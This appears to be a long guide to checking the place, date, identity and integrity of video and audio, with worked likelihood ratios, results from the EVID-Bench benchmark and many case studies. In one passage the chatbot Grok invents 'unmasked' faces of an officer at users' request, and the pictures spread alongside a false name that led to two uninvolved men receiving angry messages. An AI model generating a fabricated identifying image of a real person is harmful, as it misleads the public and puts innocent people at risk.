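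Getting the place wrong can also lead to mistakes in later checks. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a 2025 experiment in which the chatbot Grok mistook a photo of floods in Spain for one of floods in Venice. Models that got the place wrong often went on to get the date wrong too. The models were worse at dates than at places in general, which is unsurprising because a street can look the same for years.

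### Weather and shadows

Once investigators know the place, they can check the date against weather records. A mismatch is usually stronger evidence than a match. Suppose the library clip shows rain, and it rains there on four days in ten. If the stated date is right, the record will show rain, say, 95% of the time, allowing for local showers. If the date is wrong, it will show rain 40% of the time. Rain in the record therefore multiplies the odds that the date is right by about 2.4, while a dry day divides them by 12.

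Shadows can be more precise. On level ground, the height of the sun above the horizon, $h$, follows from an upright object and its shadow:

$$\tan h = \frac{\text{height of object}}{\text{length of shadow}}$$

Suppose the sun was shining after all, the library is at 52° north, and a signpost 2 metres high cast a shadow of 3.5 metres. Then $\tan h = 2/3.5 = 0.571$, so the sun was 29.7° above the horizon.

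Someone posts the clip and claims it was filmed on 10 November. The sun's highest elevation on any day in a place like this is 90° minus the latitude plus the sun's declination, which changes with the season. On 10 November the declination is about −17.3°, so the sun never gets above 20.7°, and the signpost's shadow is never shorter than 5.3 metres. The shadow in the clip is shorter than that, so the clip cannot be from that day. A small measuring error can't explain the difference, because the post would have to be 1.3 metres high instead of 2.

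On 2 March, the true date, the sun peaks at 30.9° and stands at 29.7° about 55 minutes before and after its peak. The shadow therefore fits that date, but it also fits some moment on every other day from late February to mid-October. On 21 June, for example, the sun is at 29.7° nearly five hours before and after its peak.

The direction of the shadow rules out most of these dates. At the matching times, the shadow points roughly north on 2 March but almost due west or due east on 21 June. To work out the shadow's direction, the checker needs a map that shows which way the street runs. The free tool SunCalc, which both DW Innovation and Poynter recommend, shows the sun's position for any place, day and time.

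Even when the direction is known, a shadow can match more than one date. The sun takes almost the same path on 11 October as on 2 March, so if the post had said 11 October, the shadow would have supported a false date. Bare trees in the footage might have revealed the error. Shadows also repeat every year, so they cannot show whether a clip is from 2026 or 2020. They are no use under cloud, and a sloping pavement or a wide-angle lens can distort the measurement.

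### When editing falsifies the context

Misleading cuts, reordering and splicing can also give real footage a false context by making it show a sequence of events that never took place. Like the shortened library clip, the edited footage also fails on integrity. A checker exposes these edits the same way as a false date, by finding other footage.

Days before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC broadcast a documentary with a spliced excerpt from Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021. According to PBS's *Trump's lawsuit against the BBC will to go to trial in 2027*, the film joined three quotes from two parts of the speech, almost an hour apart, so that he seemed to urge supporters in a single quote to march with him and "fight like hell". It left out a passage in which he said he wanted them to demonstrate peacefully. PBS's *BBC apologizes to Trump over misleading edit* reports that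 the BBC later accepted it had unintentionally given the impression of "a single continuous section of the speech".

The BBC apologised but denies that it defamed Trump. In December 2026 its lawyer argued in court that the implications of the clip "are true or substantially true", according to Raw Story's *BBC reverses course against Trump with bold claim in huge court battle* (2026). The sequence shown in the clip was false regardless of how the court rules on its implications.

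Every word in the excerpt was Trump's, and documentaries are full of cuts, so a viewer with only the film had little reason to suspect this one. A recording of the whole speech made the problem obvious. Reversed shots can be hard to detect for the same reason. If a clip shows one man hitting another, then cuts to the second man hitting the first, an honest edit and a reversed one could contain the same frames, so the frames are no evidence of who started it. Sometimes the clip contains a clue, such as a clock, or a shirt that is torn in the first shot and whole in the second. Otherwise the checker needs another recording, a transcript or a witness.

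Software that looks for traces of AI generation does not help either. Yu and colleagues ran two such detectors, AIDE and UnivFD, on 64 frames from each video in EVID-Bench and each of 60 genuine videos. When they averaged the frame scores, the detectors flagged almost no videos. When they counted one suspicious frame as enough to flag a video, UnivFD flagged 81% of the videos re-cut from a single source but also 78% of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.04.

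### EVID-Bench

EVID-Bench, published in June 2026, tests whether AI models can find the outside footage themselves and work out what is false. Nine professional editors produced six kinds of misleading edit, and the researchers made three more kinds with generative software. One editor turned a video of a successful leather sofa repair into a review of a cleaner that "ruined" the sofa, by showing the repaired sofa first, as if it had always been in good condition, and the damage last.

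Each model goes through the same procedure:

1. It receives 64 frames, spread evenly over the video, without sound.
2. It describes the people, places and events, notes anything odd, and writes one search query for YouTube. It has instructions not to search for elements that look generated.
3. The system downloads one result, and the model compares 16 frames from each video to decide whether the result is relevant.
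4. If it is, the model compares 64 frames from each video and lists what is false in the suspect one.
5. The model judges whether it has explained the manipulation. If not, it writes a new query, for up to six rounds.

More searching did not help. In a first-aid video with three swapped faces, the model found all three swaps when allowed six rounds of searching. When allowed eight, it also retrieved an unrelated first-aid tutorial, started listing differences from that, and found only one swap.

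Every video comes with a list of three to five false points, which its maker wrote and the team then reviewed. A point might say that an editor joined two different races into one. Three AI models judge whether a tested model's answer matches each point, and the majority decides. On a sample of 182 points, this majority agreed with human judges 94.5% of the time for GPT-5.5's answers. If video $i$ has $g_i$ false points and the model finds $m_i$ of them, the two scores for $N$ videos are

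$$\text{points found} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i g_i}, \qquad \text{videos fully explained} = \frac{\text{number of videos with } m_i = g_i}{N}$$

GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models, with 61.43% of the points and 43.24% of the videos. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with 58.34% and 38.74%. GPT-5.5's results vary widely with the kind of manipulation.

| What the maker did | Points found | Videos fully explained |
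| --- | --- | --- |
| **Generated material in real footage** | | |
| Swapped a face | 11.11% | 4.17% |
| Inserted a generated shot | 16.67% | 8.33% |
| Added, removed or replaced an object | 13.89% | 4.17% |
| **One source, re-edited** | | |
| Left out a critical part | 72.92% | 60.00% |
| Reversed cause and effect | 55.32% | 36.00% |
| Rearranged shots to change the impression | 74.00% | 52.00% |
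| **Several sources, combined** | | |
| Told a false story with unrelated clips | 82.24% | 51.85% |
| Exaggerated or played down a real event | 98.91% | 86.96% |
| Gave an event a false time, place or attribution | 88.46% | 84.00% |

The averages combine very different results for videos with and without generated material. On the 150 videos without generated material, GPT-5.5 found about 79% of the points and fully explained 61% of the videos. On the 72 with generated material, it found about 14% of the points and fully explained 4 videos.

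### Why generated insertions were so much harder

The gap between 98.91% and 11 to 17% has several causes, and I don't think the models' weak visual perception explains all of it.

When a video exaggerates a real event, the model can easily search for that event. Once it has the original footage, the extra shots stand out because they show a different place or crowd. A further search can find where those shots came from.

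A generated shot has no source, so a search can at best find the original video without it. The model then has to determine whether the shot was taken from another video or generated. Yu and colleagues found that models usually gave the first, more familiar explanation. In a magic-show video with generated shots of an excited audience, one model flagged the reactions as out of place but attributed them to a later episode as the probable source. A search cannot rule that out, because the later episode may just be hard to find.

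When faces or objects had been swapped, comparing the video with the original often failed to expose the change. The people, the room and the order of events matched, and models tended to check no further. In a home-repair video, the maker had replaced a broom on the wall with a large hammer and changed the tools in the presenter's hand. A model that had the original classified the fake as a faithful reproduction.

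The way the videos were selected also widened the gap. Yu and colleagues kept a generated video only if both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to spot the manipulation by looking. For the edited videos, the models only had to understand the story as the editor intended, which is a milder condition. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't used to select videos and still found only 8 to 14% of the points in the generated categories.

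People showed the opposite pattern. Three researchers with editing experience, who could search the web, checked 54 of the videos. They found 64.81% of the points where there was generated material, but only 48.00% of those where editors had combined several sources. Overall they found 57.50% of the points and fully explained 37.04% of the videos, slightly below GPT-5.5's scores on the full set. These figures are rough, with only 18 videos in each category, but they suggest that people and models could divide the work, with models finding the sources and people comparing the pictures.

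### What the scores say about ordinary clips

EVID-Bench is harder than the material fact-checkers handle in one important respect. It excludes every video that the two models could recognise as fake unaided, while many fakes in circulation are careless. It also has no clips like the Urda one, where the footage is unedited and a single match refutes the caption.

It is easier in other respects. The editors chose source videos that a search could plausibly find, whereas the original of a real clip may be in a private chat or nowhere online. The instructions also describe the video as a suspected forgery and list the kinds of manipulation to consider. This may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.90% of the points even though it retrieved the original for only 32% of the videos. Some of the difference will come from other footage of the same events, which also counts as evidence, and some may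 be informed guessing.

A model biased toward finding forgery may also report it in genuine footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported manipulation in 16.7% of 60 genuine videos, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so in 5%. Most of these errors involved everyday scenes and product reviews, probably because casual editing looks suspicious. Yu and colleagues give no such figure for GPT-5.5, so a checker can't judge from its score alone how much to trust its reports of manipulation.

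Nobody seems to have published EVID-Bench results for the models released since. Anthropic's photo test suggests that newer models would recognise more places and so write better queries. Better queries would help most with edited footage and less with generated insertions, where models often had the right original and still missed the change.

### Searching for the claim or for the footage

Other systems also look for outside evidence, but their search queries limit what they can find. FakeAgent, the system in *From Manipulation to Mistrust*, divides the work among several AI agents. One estimates whether the video and its text are enough for a confident answer. If not, another builds a query from the title or key text and searches established media and reference sites such as Wikipedia, a third picks out the relevant passages, and a fourth combines everything into a verdict with an explanation.

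This works for invented events, because a search finds no reliable reports of them, but it works much less well for recycled footage. A query built from the Urda post would have found many reliable reports of the fatal train crash at Urda, but none would have shown that the video was six years old. A system has to search for the images themselves to find that out.

*EviScene* (2026) checks whether the scene in an image has factual support, regardless of how the image was produced. Its agent starts by inspecting the image, then searches the web for text and similar images, reads the sources and compares the image with the reference pictures it finds. The test set has 10,174 images, of which the evidence supports 3,114 and refutes 7,060. This method would be sensible for checking single frames from a video, but it could not reveal a reversed sequence, because each frame would pass on its own.

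## Identity: is this the person named?

Footage from the right place and the right day can still carry the wrong name. If someone posts the library clip and calls the mayor the leader of the opposition, matching the street and the shadows won't expose the mistake. Asking "is it really her?" also runs together several questions that need different evidence:

- whether the face or voice matches known recordings of the named person
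- whether software synthesised the face or voice
- whether another human being, such as an impersonator or a lookalike, is performing
- whether someone has put a name to a stranger

A voice that sounds like the named person may be a synthetic clone or a skilled human impressionist. A stranger can be misidentified as the named person without resembling them, because most viewers don't know what that person looks like. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, social media users shared a photo of another woman and said it was Good. Briceño (2026), in *This isn’t a photo of Renee Nicole Good*, traced it to a 2020 Facebook post by the English department of Good's university.

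### Why "no sign of AI" doesn't identify anyone

In May 2026 two media outlets released recordings attributed to Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras. The website behind the leak said there was a high probability that the voices were human, and cited the voice-analysis company Phonexia as its source. Phonexia denies any part in verifying them, according to *Hondurasgate* (2026), an expert report on three of the recordings.

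The two forensic teams that contributed to that report both eventually judged one recording probably real and the other two possibly manipulated. Neither team reported comparing the voice with known samples of Hernández, and one worked entirely from automatic detection results without listening to the files. So "probably real" means that a person probably spoke those words, and a recording of a talented mimic would have got the same result.

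A larger set of disputed recordings comes from Bolivia, where at least a dozen attributed to Fernando Cerimedo, an Argentine former government adviser, circulated between mid-August and late October 2026. Mendoza (2026), in *Dos meses de audios bajo sospecha*, reports signs of AI manipulation in some of them and none in others, and points out that a recording without such signs may still be incomplete or edited. The speaker may also be someone other than Cerimedo. No official examiner had tested any of the recordings by the start of November.

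### Turning a voice into numbers

To find out who is speaking, an examiner compares the disputed voice with recordings that are known to be of the named person. Software usually does this in four steps:

1. It isolates the speech of one person and cuts it into slices a few hundredths of a second long.
2. It measures how much energy each slice has in different frequency bands, which depends partly on the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth.
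3. A neural network, trained on thousands of speakers, converts these measurements into a fixed list of numbers, often a few hundred. Training makes the lists similar for recordings of the same person and different for recordings of different people.
4. It scores how similar the lists from the disputed and known recordings are.

A common score is the cosine similarity of the two lists $a$ and $b$:

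$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction, and lower the more they differ.

A Georgian case from October 2024 shows why such a score is hard to interpret. A Telegram channel published a phone call in which a man introduced himself to a spokesperson for the international election observers as Giorgi Taktakishvili, co-founder of the civic movement Vote for Europe. The spokesperson confirmed receiving the call, but Taktakishvili denied making it. Myth Detector's *What do we know about the “terrorist” phone call* therefore considers two explanations, a synthetic voice and a human caller using his name. One tool, Resemblyzer, gave the caller's voice and Taktakishvili's a similarity of 0.66, while another gave 24.14%.

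Neither number is the probability that Taktakishvili made the call. To interpret 0.66, an examiner has to know what scores the tool gives to pairs of recordings from one speaker and from two, under similar conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that same-speaker pairs average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.07, different-speaker pairs average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and both follow a bell curve. The likelihood ratio is the height of one curve at 0.66 divided by the height of the other:

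$$\frac{f_{\text{same}}(0.66)}{f_{\text{different}}(0.66)} = \frac{0.77}{3.76} \approx 0.20$$

The score is then about five times as probable if somebody else was speaking. But the line may have been bad. If same-speaker pairs of that quality average only 0.70 and different-speaker pairs 0.55, both with a standard deviation of 0.10, a score of 0.66 is instead 1.7 times as probable if Taktakishvili was speaking, which is weak evidence for a match.

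The rest of the evidence in the Georgian case was also mixed. One AI detector returned scores from 13% to 99% on its tests, another found no AI, and four of six further classifiers put the probability of AI above 50%. An analyst heard a Russian accent and a voice deeper than Taktakishvili's. The startup Validia also noticed the accent but found other features of the voice very similar to his. It suggested speech-to-speech conversion, which gives a performer's speech someone else's voice but keeps the performer's delivery, and could also keep the performer's accent.

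The most useful clue, which could be spotted without software, was that the caller referred to the movement as "Choose Europe", a mistake its co-founder is unlikely to make. Myth Detector concluded that someone had manipulated Taktakishvili's voice. The evidence that he wasn't the caller is much stronger than the evidence that AI was involved, since the accent and the wrong name would fit a Russian-speaking prankster just as well.

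### Three explanations at once

Voice comparison can't confirm identity on its own either, because a good voice clone also matches. It helps to treat the genuine speaker, a clone and an impersonator as competing explanations and consider how each test changes their likelihood. The figures in this example are invented, and the example assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

| | Genuine speaker | Voice clone | Impersonator |
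| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before any test | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that a detector finds no AI | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Probability after the detector finds no AI | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| Chance that the voice comparison matches | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| Probability after both results | 82% | 16% | 2% |

The detector's result raises the probability of an impersonator. The voice comparison then nearly rules out an impersonator but does little to rule out a clone. A 16% chance of a clone is far too high for a newsroom to attribute a career-ending remark to a politician, so the checker still needs other evidence, such as phone records or a witness to the call.

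### Three leaked recordings from 2025

Archimandrite Dorote, a senior Georgian Orthodox monk, had preached at anti-government protests in Tbilisi (DFWatch, 2026). In a leaked call, a speaker said to be Dorote withdrew his support for the protests. Wojciak and anlen report that fact-checkers asked the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force whether AI had produced the recording, whether it was authentic and whether he was really the speaker. They were right to ask about the speaker as well as AI, because an opponent could have hired a mimic to discredit him. His public sermons provide plenty of speech for comparison, although people sound different on the phone than when they address a crowd. Wojciak and anlen don't report what the experts concluded.

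In a Bolivian case, experts cloned the voice of businessman Marcelo Claure to help assess a leaked recording in which he supposedly discussed his influence over the country's media. Genuine samples show how Claure sounds, and a clone gives an example of how software alters his voice. A flaw that appears in the leak and the clone but not in the genuine samples, such as unnaturally even breathing, is evidence of cloning. Finding no shared flaw is weaker evidence that the voice is real, because a forger may have used a different tool. For a fair comparison, the examiner has to degrade the clone and the genuine samples to the quality of the leak.

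A native Spanish linguist provided the decisive help with a recording attributed to Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, by identifying speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm it as authentic. Grammar is useful to compare when the sound is poor. At least one alleged Morales call reached the experts as a copy made by playing it on another device, which distorts the fine acoustic detail that software measures but leaves the word order intact. A clone usually speaks a script written by someone else, who may not know the speaker's habits. A forger with enough transcripts could imitate those habits, so the linguist's finding is supporting evidence, not proof.

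La Nación's *Fiscalía boliviana abre investigación contra Morales* reports that Morales rejected one such recording in June 2025, a call in which a voice told a follower to block roads, and that a senator close to him blamed AI. It is unclear whether the linguist examined the same call.

A recording can mislead even when the speaker is correctly identified. In May 2026 a Bolivian deputy minister presented a recording of Evo Morales as evidence of a current plot. Ground News' *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales* (2026) summarises Bolivia Verifica's finding that it was made from rearranged fragments of an authentic recording, public since June 2025. The voice was Morales's, but the date was wrong and the cuts changed the context of the conversation.

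### What listeners can hear

Friends and colleagues often insist that a recording is "definitely him". Experiments suggest that this is poor evidence against a clone.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners pairs of voices and asked whether both belonged to the same person. When one was real and the other was its clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. Even if listeners always recognised two genuine recordings of one person, "it sounds like him" would favour the real speaker over a clone by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.8, or 1.25. It is much better evidence that the speaker is not a random stranger.

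Listeners in the same study correctly identified AI-generated voices about 60% of the time. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners identified 73% of synthetic clips in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. This rate may be higher because Mai and colleagues used older speech software.

Listeners also mistake real voices for artificial ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 42% of voice clones to be artificial, but also 38% of real voices. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so a listener's hunch that a voice "sounds like AI" was almost useless as evidence that it was a clone.

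The listeners in these experiments mostly heard short clips of strangers. A spouse might do better, particularly in a long conversation that draws on shared memories. But cloning software has improved since, so these results probably overstate how well listeners would do today.

### Comparing faces

Face-recognition software works much like voice comparison. It converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two faces' lists are, and the score needs the same kind of calibration. Forensic examiners also compare features one at a time, such as the ears, hairline, scars and moles, and allow for the camera angle, lens and lighting. A clear difference in a permanent feature can rule a person out, but a shared feature is strong evidence only if it is rare.

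Suppose one man in 200 has a mole in a certain place and one in 20 has a certain shape of earlobe. If the features are independent, one man in 4,000 has both. When an examiner finds both on the man in the video and on the suspect, the likelihood ratio is about 4,000, provided the pictures are sharp enough. But in a country with 40 million men, about 10,000 have both features. The match is therefore strong evidence if other evidence already points to this man, but weak if the resemblance is the only reason anyone suspected him.

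Face-swap software makes the middle of the face resemble the target, so a forged video would match there too. The ears, hair, neck and hands often still belong to the performer, so they are better to check.

A video published on 22 July 2024 supposedly showed President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines sniffing a white powder. A day later, the cybercrime offices of the country's police and National Bureau of Investigation announced that the man was "definitely not" Marcos because his facial features differed from the president's. The news site Rappler ran the video through a detection tool, which reported 81.8% confidence in a face swap. VERA Files sent the video and a sharper copy from August to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which found signs of a face swap.

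These findings are consistent, although they concern different questions. An imperfect swap onto another man's head would produce both the mismatched features and the traces of AI, while a lookalike would produce only the mismatch. "Definitely" was too strong for a one-day comparison of such a poor-quality video, and the investigators worked for the government whose president they were clearing, so the later examinations outside government matter. The vlogger who published the video said tests had found it untampered, but she named neither the examiners nor their software.

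### Models of how one person moves

People have habits of movement that a forger may not copy. One politician raises her eyebrows whenever she lifts her head, and another presses his lips together before bad news. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*. For each ten-second clip they tracked 20 signals, including the movements of facial muscles, the tilt of the head and the opening of the mouth, and calculated how strongly every pair of signals moved together. Twenty signals give

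$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

pairs, and those 190 correlations served as a profile of the speaker. A model trained only on genuine footage of, say, Barack Obama then judged whether a new clip fitted his profile.

This test doesn't require knowing how a forger made the fake, and it also applies to human impersonators, whom Agarwal and colleagues included. A face swap of Obama shows his face moving with the performer's habits. Lip-sync fakes are harder to catch because the head movements are Obama's own and only their connection with the mouth is wrong. The profile also depends on the setting, since people move differently in a prepared address than in a lively interview.

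In March 2022 a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Boháček and Farid (2022) responded with *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, which adds hand gestures and vocal traits to the facial ones and raises the number of correlations to 780. They trained the model on more than eight hours of genuine video of him. *ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2021) needs only a few reference videos of a new person, because its network has learned from many people what distinguishes one person's way of moving from another's.

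All three works predate today's video generators. NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse December 2025* (2025) reports that forgers used speeches and interviews of Indian politicians and officers to convincingly copy their mannerisms as well as their voices. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu expects fakes to move further towards real-time video that reproduces the nuances of a person's appearance (University at Buffalo, 2026). A match with the profile is weaker evidence of a real person than it was in 2019, though a mismatch is still worth investigating.

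Little-known people are at a disadvantage with all these methods, because each needs reference material that the checker knows to be genuine.

| Method | What the checker needs |
| --- | --- |
| Voice comparison | Clean speech by the person, ideally in the same language and over a similar microphone or phone line |
| Cloning for comparison | The same, plus the software and skill to make a good clone |
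| Linguistic comparison | Enough unscripted speech to show habits, and an expert in the dialect |
| Face comparison | Sharp pictures from a similar angle and of a similar date |
| Movement model | From a few videos to several hours, in a similar setting |

A president has thousands of hours of authentic footage online for comparison, while a school caretaker may appear in only two wedding videos. Lyu writes in DT Next's *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that a few seconds of audio are enough for a convincing clone, so a forger could work from a voicemail greeting that gives an examiner almost nothing to compare. For private people, a checker usually does better to ask the person, relatives and colleagues for recordings, and to establish where the person was when the video was supposedly filmed.

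### Faces that software invents

The officer who shot Renee Good wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. Within hours, users of X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" him, and it produced pictures of an unmasked man. Lead Stories' *Photos Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Good Shooting Made By Grok* (2026) confirms that Grok made them from screenshots of the masked officer, whom nobody had recorded without the mask.

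The name "Steve Grove" spread with the pictures. At least two men of that name who had nothing to do with the shooting received angry messages, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). One owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and another was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (Thompson, 2026) notes that the newspaper had identified the officer as someone else.

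Nobody has shown that the invented face led people to Grove. NPR could not establish where the name came from, and Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* suggests that the name may have started with the publisher. The picture may only have made an existing rumour look like an identification. The gun-shop owner told a local newspaper that he had "20 inches of hair", did not work for the immigration service and was not in Minnesota.

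Software that enlarges or unmasks a face can't recover the real one, because the missing detail isn't in the picture. Suppose a face covers 20 by 20 pixels and software enlarges it to 200 by 200. The camera recorded 400 brightness values, and the new picture has 40,000. The software fills in the rest with whatever usually accompanies such values in its training pictures. If a mask covers the mouth and chin, the camera records nothing of them, so the software draws ones that plausibly go with the eyes, and a second attempt can produce a different man.

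The likelihood ratio makes the same point. Let $V$ be the visible part of the face and $G$ the part that the software generates. If the software receives only $V$, then $G$ depends on $V$ and chance, whoever is under the mask:

$$\frac{P(G \mid V, \text{ the officer is Grove})}{P(G \mid V, \text{ the officer is someone else})} = 1$$

A resemblance between Grove and the generated chin would therefore not be evidence of identity. Any evidence is in the eyes and forehead, which the original frame shows better. Combining several video frames can add real detail, because each may record something slightly different, but only for parts of the face that the camera saw.

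Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat makes a similar argument in CP24's *AI enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026), describing ordinary people who "upscale" pictures to find out what happened and add details that never existed. The newsletter article *Computer, Enhance* describes users doing the same to a picture of a masked suspect in another case. The error can also work in a suspect's favour. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, an AI-sharpened surveillance photo looked unlike the arrested man's mugshot, and some users concluded that police had the wrong man.

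A light blur leaves some information about a face in the image. Tech Policy Press' *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces* describes a test on a published photo of two children whose faces were blurred. Commercial tools produced plausible faces that may not have been the children's own but suggested their age, sex, ethnicity and general likeness. So an enhanced face can be too unreliable to identify someone and still put a child at risk. Newsrooms that want to protect people should cover their faces completely.

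### Searching for a stranger's face

Checking whether a video shows a named person requires comparing two faces. A face-search engine instead compares an unknown face with millions of others and returns the most similar, so its results are full of lookalikes.

Suppose a database covers 50 million people, and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million and finds the right person 90% of the time if he is in the database. A search returns about 50 wrong people and at most one right one, so a match picked at random has less than a 2% chance of being correct. If the checker knows from other evidence that the person lives in a town with 50,000 of the people in the database, the search should return an average of 0.05 wrong matches there, and a match in the town is about 95% likely to be right. If the face is half covered and the error rate is one in 10,000, the search would return about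 five wrong matches in the town, and the chance that a match there is right would drop to about 15%. If the person isn't in the database, every match is wrong.

Misidentifying someone can have serious consequences. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he didn't commit after face-recognition software matched his driving-licence photo with a still from a shop's security camera. An online crowd has fewer safeguards than a police force and can't withdraw a name once thousands have copied it.

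There is still a case for face search. Human rights investigators sometimes have no other lead to a soldier who filmed himself committing a crime, and the public has a legitimate interest in knowing which official used force. These arguments are much weaker for a bystander, a victim or a child, and searching for them also gives their faces to a company they never dealt with. Most checks don't require a name. To show that the same man appears in two videos of a protest, a checker can compare his jacket, bag and position in the crowd. An ordinary reverse image search would have been enough to refute the false photo of Renee Good.

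If a search produces a name, the checker should treat it as a lead and confirm it with evidence independent of the face. The checker should also contact the person before publishing and consider leaving the name out even if it is right.

### What a denial is worth

Asking the person named is a basic part of the check, but a bare denial is weak evidence because people have reason to deny an embarrassing recording whether or not it is real. If 90% of people would deny a genuine one and 99% would deny a fake, a denial multiplies the odds that the recording is fake by 1.1.

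Some people blame AI for genuine recordings. The Mexican entertainer Imelda Tuñón first called a leaked recording AI-generated, then confirmed on television that it was real and said she had made that claim to contain the fallout (Particle.news' *Imelda Tuñón Retracts Deepfake Claim*). An admission like hers is much stronger evidence than a denial, since few people would falsely admit to an embarrassing recording.

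A denial is more convincing when it includes details that others can check. Taktakishvili pointed out that his own movement was misnamed, and the gun-shop owner pointed to his hair and his home in another state. Cerimedo's defence has so far been more general. He says the recordings aren't his, and his lawyer says experts she consulted consider them deepfakes (eju.tv's *Cerimedo dice que no son sus audios* (2026)). The defence has announced an international examination, which would be more convincing if the examiners published their reference samples and methods.

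Bolivia's president, Rodrigo Paz, whose voice supposedly appears in one of the Cerimedo case recordings, stopped short of denying them. He said that with AI you can no longer tell, and left the matter to the courts (Erbol's *Paz deja a la justicia verificar audios del caso Cerimedo* (2026)). His response is a reason to test the recordings, but it isn't evidence of who is speaking in them.

Another participant can sometimes establish who was speaking. Cerimedo's former partner, Nadia Beller, says the excerpts she released came from a single recording, which she divided by subject. Her account needs corroboration because she is in a bitter dispute with him, but verifiers can ask her for the full recording and the phone she used to make it.

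Some people accept that they are the person recorded but dispute the recording itself. When a recording of the Georgian official Zurab Abashidze leaked, OC Media reports, he confirmed that he had spoken to the other man two years earlier but denied that the recording was legitimate. Voice comparison adds little here, because the voice could be Abashidze's even if someone had changed what he said.

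## Integrity: have the sound or the pictures been altered?

The dispute over Abashidze's recording is about integrity, meaning whether anyone has changed the sound or pictures in a way that alters what a viewer would conclude. A checker can test this by asking whether someone who watched the original would answer the disputed question differently from someone who watched the posted version. How serious an edit is therefore depends on the question.

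MediaReview, a set of labels that fact-checkers attach to images, video and sound, takes a similar approach. *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration* defines an image or sound recording as "original" if there is no evidence that anyone has misleadingly altered it, even if it contains false claims.

A Georgian court case shows why the effect of a change matters. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force examined a video presented as evidence against protesters. A detection tool flagged it as AI because of blurred areas and a red circle around a key detail. Wojciak and anlen report that the force's experts recognised these as ordinary editing overlays that pointed out relevant details without deceiving viewers.

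The tool correctly detected that someone had altered the pictures, but altered pictures aren't necessarily deceptive. Viewers know that a red circle was added to the footage. Blurring needs more care because it removes information. If the trial depends on whether a protester was holding a stone and the blur covers his hand, the court needs the unblurred file.

### Edits that test the definition

Most edits can go either way, as these invented examples show.

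| Edit | Harmless | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cropping | A vertical crop loses some sky | A tight crop makes 40 people look like a packed square |
| Subtitles | The text matches the speech | "We may close it" becomes "We will close it" |
| Blurring | A blur hides a bystander's face | A blur hides an empty hand |
| Noise reduction | Software removes hiss behind a clear voice | Software turns a mumbled "can" into "can't" |
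| AI upscaling | Software sharpens a sign that was already legible | Software draws a gun in an empty hand |
| Translation dubbing | A labelled dub is faithful to the speech | The dub drops a condition |
| Satire | Viewers know it is a joke | A copy without the label passes for news |

False subtitles are hard to classify because they completely mislead viewers who don't speak the language but leave the speech intact. Treating them as a false claim about what the speaker said is more useful than calling the video altered, because a second translator can refute that claim from the same file. A verdict of "altered video" would suggest that someone had changed the speech.

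AI dubbing replaces the speech with a clone of the speaker's voice in another language, and may redraw the lips to match. A detector that flags the dubbed video is correct, even if the translation is perfect. To judge whether the dub misleads, the checker has to find the original and have someone translate it.

Cameras reduce noise automatically. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) describes how manufacturers and software correct faulty pixels, random noise, dark corners and lens distortion. Even an untouched camera file has already been processed, so "unprocessed" can't be the standard. But newer sound software can add things that nobody said. *ArtiFree* (2025) contrasts older methods, which mainly distort or suppress existing speech, with generative ones, which can insert or swap speech sounds and add breaths. Under severe noise, generative methods can produce the wrong words or change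 the speaker's voice, according to *PASE* (2025). A cleaned-up copy can help a checker decide where to listen, but any quotation should come from the original recording.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of generative AI must mark manipulated content in a machine-readable way, but only if the manipulation goes beyond "standard editing" (Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026)). The law firm Covington lists examples from the draft guidelines, which exempt noise reduction but require a mark on colourised black-and-white pictures. That may be a workable rule for companies, but it isn't a reliable test of integrity, because colour rarely changes what a viewer concludes about a battle, while one wrong word in a cleaned-up recording can change that conclusion completely.

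### An upscaled frame from Minneapolis

In January 2026 immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. Someone used AI software to sharpen a blurry frame from a bystander's video. In the sharpened image a kneeling agent has no head or hands, and a boot looks like a block of ice. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that the picture reached the Senate floor.

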